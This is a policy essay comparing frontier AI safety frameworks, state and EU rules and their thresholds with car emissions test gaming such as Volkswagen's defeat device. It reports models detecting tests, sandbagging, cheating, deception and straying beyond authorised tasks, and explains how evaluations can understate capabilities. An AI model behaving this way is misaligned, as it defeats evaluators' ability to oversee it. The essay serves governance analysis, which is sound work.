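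The merger cases are also relevant here, because a single company with a good lawyer can set up a structure like Nvidia and Groq's. Suppose an independent cloud company sells a laboratory's model under its own name, collects $900 million from customers and pays the laboratory 40 per cent of that as a royalty. The laboratory's revenue is then $360 million. This need not be avoidance, since cloud companies sell models for ordinary commercial reasons. But the state laws have no counterpart to Rule 801.90 for cases where it is.

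Companies can also stay below a size threshold by dividing ownership so that nobody has control. HSF Kramer describes a new company in which two partners hold 49 per cent each and an outsider holds 2 per cent. Because nobody controls the company and it has no balance sheet yet, it does not meet the HSR Act's company-size test, however rich the partners are. The state AI laws also use control to decide whose sales count, so a laboratory with the same ownership might count only its own.

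Wollmann's findings on deterrence apply only partly to frontier developers. The antitrust agencies usually heard nothing about an exempt merger, whereas a small frontier developer must still file its basic reports. The state would know that the model exists, but not what its developer had tested.

The HSR Act drops its company-size test for deals above $535.5 million, which lets it cover rich companies that report small sales and assets. A state could do the same for AI by applying the revenue test only to models trained with between 10^26 and, say, 10^27 operations. Above 10^27, a developer would need a framework even if it had never sold anything.

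## Company safety frameworks: capability evaluations as triggers

The state AI laws use compute and revenue to decide which developers need a safety framework. The developers then write the framework themselves, including the test result that will oblige them to act. Companies started writing these frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

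The company that would have to pay for safeguards or delay a product also chooses the capability evaluation, runs it and interprets the result.

### When a company has to test

Each framework has an evaluation trigger, which sets when the company must test a model, and capability thresholds, which set the results that require stronger safeguards. If nothing triggers an evaluation, the company may never learn that a model has crossed a threshold.

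The early frameworks tied evaluations to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and finds methods that get twice as much out of each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. The table compares the first frameworks, including those of OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024), with later wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

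| Company | First framework | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a public model that is "significantly more capable" |
| OpenAI | Every rise of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic advance | Every frontier model it plans to release, some new agents, and significant changes in how people can use a model |
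| Google DeepMind | An aim of every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | The first outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions with materially better performance |

All three companies have replaced triggers based on a multiple of compute with ones based on judgement. They have good reason to, since compute misses much of the danger that tools and fine-tuning can add, but the new triggers are harder to verify. An employee or auditor could have checked whether effective compute had risen fourfold, but could argue for weeks about whether a model is "significantly more capable". Anthropic also extends its trigger to models it uses only internally. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that such a model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed.

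Anthropic's first policy also required a buffer, with tests showing that a model would stay below a dangerous level of capability even with six times its effective compute. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, which left a 50% margin. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Its latest round of evaluations had also finished three days late, and it had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy.

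Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. Still, the company had failed to follow its own rules and responded in part by relaxing them, which a regulated firm can't normally do.

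### What result calls for safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

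Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company runs early-warning evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. In April 2026 it added another level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. Frontier Risk's newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

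Anthropic has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known types, and the other covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The remaining two thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage important work and AI that automates research.

The companies have repeatedly changed both the thresholds and what happens when a model reaches them. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only more testing. It said the ability, at the level it had originally set, didn't justify those safeguards. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the attackers its next security standard had to stop. Anthropic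 argued that the threats in question didn't depend much on a few employees stealing a model. The argument may be sound, but the change made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, notes that under the original policy Anthropic would have paused development if it couldn't put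 the required safeguards in place.

Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer, so the world may be less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. The blogger Zvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. They can both be right. Anthropic removed the feature that made its promise to pause valuable, which was that it didn't depend on the company's view of its competitors.

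OpenAI had made a smaller move in the same direction in April 2025. Its new framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also dropped its rule against releasing any model above "medium risk". This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule scored models after safeguards, so a dangerous model could already pass if its safeguards lowered its score. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new test as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

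AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic of AI companies, calls the new version clearly better at explaining how tests and safeguards fit together. It adds that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it barely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

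The new framework also removed persuasion, which the first had treated as a possible source of catastrophe. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem by other means. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society must address part of the problem but denies that this excuses the company. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The same ability can therefore require an assessment under one company's framework but not under another's.

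### "Not a frontier model" and "experimental"

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, the report on tests and risks that usually accompanies its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. Adler told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing.

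OpenAI's answer may well have been correct. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than the widely used GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released more capable models with system cards. However, the company had published no measurable definition of "frontier", so outsiders could not check the claim. In the framework it issued the next day, the same word determines which models need an evaluation.

Google's dispute was about the status of an experimental release. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, at first for paying users and developers, and opened it to everyone within days. Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and explained the delay by calling the first version experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where leading developers agreed to assess risks before deployment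 and be open about how they did it. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

In both episodes, the published evidence of testing was missing or late, but this doesn't prove that either company skipped its tests. Both companies may also have chosen their labels for ordinary commercial reasons, since an "experimental" release warns users to expect faults. But once millions of people can use a model, the label no longer limits the harm it could do, and a framework that begins at "general release" would let the company benefit from a launch before the duty starts.

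### Safeguards without proof

In several cases, companies have acted before a test proved they had to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these protections, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

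The wording of Anthropic's framework helps explain the company's decision. Since October 2024, it had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under such a rule, an unclear result counts against the developer. If the rule had instead required proof that the model was dangerous, Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 with the old safeguards on the same result.

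Adding safeguards can also be easier than proving that a model doesn't need them. Showing that a model can't help with a weapon may take months of expert testing, while filters on the relevant questions annoy some users but let the company sell the product. A cancelled release is better evidence that a company will accept a real commercial cost. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The public reports don't connect the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to a particular threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so managers' judgement may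 have played a larger part than the written trigger.

### Why a low score proves little

A test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model. Suppose a model completes a step in making a toxin in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent and the user can tell when one has worked, the model's chance of succeeding at least once is 41 per cent in five attempts and 65 per cent in ten. The model would therefore fall below a 50 per cent threshold if testers allowed five attempts and above it if they allowed ten.

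In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step, but it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. An evaluation can understate a model's abilities without any deception, because a team with a release date stops trying to improve the score, and a competitor or criminal with more time gets better results. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address elicitation.

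A company can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so it uses substitute tests, such as questions about laboratory protocols. A model's results on these may understate or overstate how useful it would be for the real task. Small tests are also imprecise. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a set, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a reassuring result may not carry over to ordinary use.

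A high score is usually more informative than a low one because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks, although it can cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating. Before trusting the scores, METR got OpenAI to answer a checklist of assurances.

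### Twice the normal pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to design a test for a danger. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would also cross it. This means progress at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. The automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

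In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a total improvement of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace, because twice the input rarely produces twice the progress.

Anthropic clarified this distinction in April 2026. In a revision that took effect on 8 July, it added that even if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, the threshold would not be crossed unless the overall pace increased. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway improvement, whereas a steady trend might continue as before. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR later examined whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as of a week after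 the revision took effect.

In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart.

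METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report that they had. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

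On 10 November, Anthropic reported in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". It had not reached that conclusion about any current model. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration the company observes or expects. A forecast gives earlier warning than a benchmark, which shows a faster trend only after the research that caused it. But in the filing, Anthropic didn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

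Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It must delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors have better protection. Otherwise it has plans for security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review of certain reports. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allowed this pause but didn't require it.

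Zvi predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a laboratory would change or ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He also expected the laboratory to respond to an obviously dangerous model that was technically still below the threshold. If he is right, the decisions depend mostly on the people in charge, and the threshold mainly gives them a reason to examine the model.

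### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. A finding that no model has crossed the threshold therefore leaves outside review optional, unless the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one. Anthropic has invited METR to review reports even when the policy didn't require it.

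In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both its original review and an updated one.

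The evaluators still depend on the company for most of their evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. With this access, evaluators can find weak reasoning in the company's argument, but they would probably miss an ability that nobody at the company had looked for.

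Even when evaluators get longer access, the company can keep their evidence out of the published report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, especially for someone worried about a race between developers, but it leaves readers to take the conclusion largely on trust.

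In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could watch how testers choose a prompt or decide when to stop, which a reviewer can't reconstruct from the finished report. But measurement may become harder even for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to automated research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

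### When breaking a framework breaks the law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Assembly committee that considered the bill in July 2025 added a duty to include capability thresholds. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a breach carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

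California's law covers catastrophes that arise in specified ways, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Mass persuasion isn't one of them, so the law gives OpenAI no reason to restore the persuasion threshold it removed.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this classification also required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. If so, OpenAI had violated its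 own framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes.

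The dispute is over whether one condition is enough or both must hold, the same point that let Nvidia sell the A800 chip under the first US export rule. But the government wrote the rule that applied to Nvidia, while OpenAI wrote its own and published its clarification in the report that accompanied the model. OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters always meant, but a developer that can decide what a trigger means on release day is in a much stronger position than any other regulated firm in these cases. No enforcement action appears to have followed.

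The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with shipping a model. But OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by classifying the model as High before it had proof. If it had waited for definitive evidence, it would not have classified the model as High, and there would have been no grounds for the complaint. A law that punishes developers for failures after a precautionary classification, but not for failing to classify, gives them a reason to be less cautious.

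### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone further towards specifying what a threshold must look like. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For models with systemic risk, the safety and security chapter requires signatories to divide each such risk into tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can define other criteria for accepting it.

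Signatories must also set points during a model's development for running lighter evaluations. These points can depend on time, training compute, a new stage of development, or wider access and new tools. The Code keeps the older idea of scheduled tests but lets each company set the schedule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document based mainly on this chapter, likewise combines suggested wording with placeholders for a developer to fill in.

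A signatory doesn't need independent outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must present materially the same risks, must not score higher on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin of error, and must have no known differences likely to increase the risk.

OpenAI could have defended GPT-4.1 on much the same grounds, since more capable models were already on the market. Under the Code, it would have had to compare GPT-4.1 with a named model and provide scores that an official could examine, instead of stating that GPT-4.1 wasn't at the frontier. This is an improvement, but it also gives developers a new reason to be satisfied with low scores, because testing the new model less thoroughly than the old one may let them avoid outside scrutiny. Developers should therefore have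 to use the same elicitation methods for both models, and rerun the older model's tests if their methods have improved.

### Whether binding rules reward vague ones

SB 53 puts a developer at greater legal risk if its safety promises are clearer. Suppose one developer promises to add a certain filter to any model that scores above 50 per cent on a named test, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards for any model that it determines to be significantly more dangerous. Both then release a model that scores 60 per cent without the filter. A prosecutor can prove the first developer's breach with two documents, but would have to show that the second had determined its model to be significantly more dangerous, which it denies.

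The timing doesn't show that SB 53 made the existing frameworks vaguer. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a general argument in October 2024, and OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, months before the bill became law. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework appeared eight weeks after the law took effect, but the company gave competition between developers as its main reason.

There is better evidence that companies respond in another way, by keeping the legal document separate from their own safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions and includes, in OpenAI's words, "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic's policy similarly refers readers to separate compliance frameworks where a law such as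 SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently than the policy does.

Keeping the two documents separate has a legitimate purpose, because a company may be more willing to set an ambitious goal if missing it isn't an offence. But it also means that a breach of the better-known policy isn't necessarily a breach of the legal one, so anyone making a complaint like the Midas Project's would first have to establish which document contains the promise. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits how far the two can diverge.

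A developer can also amend its framework under SB 53. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold before release.

It would be better to use a simple number to trigger an outside review, then leave the choice of safeguards to judgement. Making every threshold a number would bring back the problems that led the companies to abandon fixed tests. Anthropic's policy already mentions that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter consequences. A law could make the early review compulsory and let a regulator update the tests that trigger it, so that even a developer with a vague framework would have to show its results to an outside reviewer.

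## Car emissions tests: passing the measurement

European carmakers have worked for decades under a rule much like those in AI companies' safety frameworks, because a performance test result affects what they may sell and what they pay. A manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU only after a national authority grants it "type approval". This approval includes an emissions test, in which engineers run a sample car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds and measure its exhaust. Manufacturers have long arranged and paid for these tests themselves, usually at a testing company of their choice.

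The consequences of a test result depend on the gas. A model that emits too much nitrogen oxide (NOx), which harms people's lungs, fails and can't go on sale. For carbon dioxide (CO2), standards the EU adopted in 2009 set a target for the average official figure of all the new cars a manufacturer sells, rather than a limit for each model. The manufacturer now pays €95 per car for each gram per kilometre its average is above the target. Many countries also base car taxes on a model's official CO2 figure.

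The EU target applies to an average across models, so no single model has its own limit, and looking for models bunched just below a limit would miss most of the gaming. Researchers needed a second measurement that manufacturers couldn't adjust. They used the fuel that people's cars burned on the road, which indicates CO2 emissions because nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2.

### From 9 to 42 per cent

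The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, began comparing the two figures in 2012. Tietge, Mock and colleagues (2017), in *From Laboratory to Road*, put the average gap at 9 per cent for new cars in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2016. At the 2016 gap, a car officially rated at 100 grams per kilometre (g/km) emits 142 g/km on the road.

The next edition, by Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), revised the series slightly, to 8 per cent in 2001 and 39 per cent in 2017. It draws on 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The sources include a German website where drivers log every tank of fuel, fuel-card records for company cars, and test drives by motoring magazines. The researchers averaged private and company cars separately, then weighted the two groups equally because each makes up about half of the market. In 2017 the gap was 36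 per cent for private cars and 42 per cent for company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel.

People who log every tank of fuel may not drive like everyone else, but this would explain the growing gap only if they had become less typical every year. The website's results also closely matched those of a German household survey designed to be representative. The gap grew in all 15 sources, though its exact size is less certain because their estimates for 2017 ranged from 29 to 48 per cent.

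The average new car's official emissions fell by 30 per cent between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 g/km. Tietge and colleagues applied the gap from the German website and estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 10 per cent, from 182 to 163 g/km.

### Lawful ways to a low figure

Much of the gap came from choices that the test rules left to manufacturers. The laboratory rollers simulate the resistance of the air and the road. Manufacturers supplied the settings for the rollers after timing how quickly a car slowed down on a test track. Independent organisations that repeated the measurement found more resistance than manufacturers had submitted. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that these settings explained more than a third of the gap.

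They cite another estimate that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory explained more than half. A manufacturer could start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine didn't have to recharge it. It could also test at up to 30°C, warmer than most European driving, and declare a CO2 figure 4 per cent below the one it measured.

The two estimates come from separate studies and may overlap, and neither separates lawful choices from unlawful ones. But most of the known techniques complied with the rules as written, as Nvidia's A800 chip did with the first US export limits.

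Some of the gap had other causes. Laboratories ran the test with air conditioning and entertainment systems off, while a growing share of buyers had both. Systems that switch the engine off at traffic lights also saved more fuel in the test than on the road. The best evidence of deliberate optimisation is that the gap often jumped when a manufacturer launched a redesigned model, which needed a new test. The gap stopped growing after 2015, perhaps because manufacturers had already met the 2015 target or had used up most of the flexibilities.

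### Who gained and who lost

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2018) studies the same gap using 12 years of records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers. It reports that the gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, when no European policy depended directly on fuel ratings, but exceeded 50 per cent by the 2014 models. It calculates that about 65 per cent of the improvement shown in laboratory tests since the policies began was false.

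The ICCT researchers estimate that the gap cost the average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. Reynaert and Sallee nonetheless find that buyers can benefit from gaming, because they compare it with honest compliance. In their simulations, an honest manufacturer meets the standard by steering customers towards more efficient cars that they like less, which leaves them considerably worse off. A manufacturer that games the test avoids this and charges lower prices. Misled buyers still choose the wrong car sometimes, but in many of the simulations that loss is about a tenth of what they gain from lower prices. The published version, Reynaert and Sallee (2021), also finds that buyers benefit overall, even when they are fooled.

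That calculation leaves out the harm to the climate. At $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, the 2018 paper puts the difference between apparent and real savings at $1.2 billion a year for Europe from 2010 to 2014. Governments lost too, because they had based taxes on the official figures. Honest manufacturers were at a disadvantage, and the standard made this worse by roughly tripling what one company could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

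A regulator therefore can't count on customers to expose a gamed test. Customers may well benefit if an AI company's lenient evaluation gets a useful model to market sooner, and the people a dangerous model might hurt may not be customers.

### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The researchers published the results in May 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models.

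Volkswagen's software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test. It ran the exhaust treatment fully during a test and cut it back on the road, so some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit there. *Road Tested*, a later comparison of diesel cars in Europe, counts 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. Buying back cars and compensating owners cost it much more.

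European governments and independent groups then tested other manufacturers' diesels, and *Road Tested* combines results for 541 cars. Many models emitted several times the limit on the road, although nobody had shown that their software could detect a test. Some had software that reduced the exhaust treatment in cold weather, which manufacturers said protected the engine. In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen software that kept emission controls fully working only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens those controls in normal use. The court also held that protecting the engine couldn't justify such a device if it operated for most of the year.

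### A new test and a meter in every car

The EU began replacing its old laboratory test in September 2017 with a longer, faster one that leaves manufacturers less freedom. It also added a test that measures NOx on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and most new cars have had to pass it since September 2019. The route and traffic vary, so engineers can't tune a car to one fixed sequence of speeds. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road.

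Some manufacturers also gamed the changeover to the new test. Their future CO2 targets were to be percentage cuts from a starting point set with that test, which gave them a reason to report high emissions. In 2018 the European Commission found that some were declaring higher figures than they had measured, and it changed the rules to base the starting point on measured values.

Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record their total fuel use and distance. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency covers 9.9 million cars and vans. ICCT's *Coming Back to Reality* (2022) points out that such data are reliable only if the meters are accurate, which manufacturers have to prove during type approval. Manufacturers also collect much of the data, though national authorities have gathered some at vehicle inspections since 2023. According to the European Commission,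 authorities must also test cars already in use to verify their official CO2 figures.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars. The table compares its results with the earlier series and with the 2024 figure from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of newer EU data by the campaign group T&E.

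| New cars | Laboratory test | Road data | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs, fuel cards, test drives | 8% |
| All sources, 2017 | Old | The same | 39% |
| Combustion cars, 2021 | New | Meters | 18% |
| Combustion cars, 2023 | New | Meters | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | New | Meters | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | New | Meters | 401% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2024 | New | Meters | About 500% |

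The change of method makes the old and new figures hard to compare. The German website allows a fairer comparison because its drivers have logged fuel the same way throughout. Its data show the gap falling from about 37 per cent for cars registered in 2016 to 11 or 12 per cent for those registered from 2021 to 2023. The new test therefore removed most of the gap for combustion cars, but the rest is growing slowly. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars with engines fell by 16 per cent, while their emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent.

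The meters also make a stronger rule against gaming possible. EU law requires the Commission to assess whether it could adjust each manufacturer's CO2 results from 2030 to stop the gap from growing. With such an adjustment, a manufacturer that improved only its laboratory figure would gain little or nothing.

### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed electric share

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, so its official emissions figure depends on the share of distance regulators assume it drives on electricity, called the utility factor. If a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km on its engine, its official figure is 30 g/km with an assumed share of 80 per cent and 105 g/km with a share of 30 per cent.

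If a manufacturer sells a million cars a year and a tenth of them are like this one, the higher assumed share lowers its fleet average by 7.5 g/km. If the manufacturer would otherwise exceed its target by that much, it saves about €710 million in fines.

Drivers charge plug-in hybrids far less than regulators assumed. According to T&E, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 g/km of CO2 on the road, only 14 per cent less than conventional cars. Their official average was 24 g/km. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, which covers about a million cars, attributes the gap mainly to the low share of driving done on electricity. Most of the gap therefore comes from a poor assumption in the rules and would exist even if every manufacturer had run its laboratory tests honestly.

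Manufacturers still benefit from the assumption, and they have lobbied to keep it. The EU was due to lower the assumed share on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing the change until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The Commission said the delay would give manufacturers time to invest and would encourage longer electric ranges. Member states or the European Parliament can object, and a committee vote is due on 8 December (LeRaffl, *Good on Paper*, 2026).

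The 80-kilometre condition creates a new notch. A manufacturer whose car reaches 76 kilometres has a strong reason to gain another four, either by fitting a slightly larger battery, as the Commission wants, or by getting a higher laboratory result from the same car.

### Comparing cars with AI models

In capability evaluations, as in type approval, the company being tested controls the test conditions and can tune its product to a known test. For example, an AI developer could train a model to refuse the exact questions in a test of weapons knowledge, although the model might still answer the same questions when they are reworded.

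Gaming a test is in one respect easier for an AI developer than for a carmaker. A carmaker had to do engineering work to get a low emissions figure, and investigators could later find Volkswagen's software. A developer can get a low score just by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, which may leave no evidence. A model that detects tests may also do so without anyone having programmed it to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, so an investigator might find no code or internal memo that proves intent.

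The comparison with car emissions is weakest on measurement. CO2 is measured in grams per kilometre both in a laboratory and on a motorway, so a driver can use fuel receipts to check a manufacturer's figure. There is no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and no safe way to test this in the real world. Large amounts of data are also less useful for models. Every car burns fuel on every trip, so records from a million cars reveal even a small gap between official and actual emissions. Catastrophic misuse is rare, so millions of harmless conversations provide little evidence about it.

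Outsiders can more easily check abilities that show up in ordinary work, such as finding flaws in software. They can buy access to a released model and compare its performance with the developer's published score, much as the researchers in West Virginia tested cars already on the road. But a released model usually has safeguards that hide part of what it can do, and outsiders can't test a model the developer keeps for its own use unless the developer gives them access.
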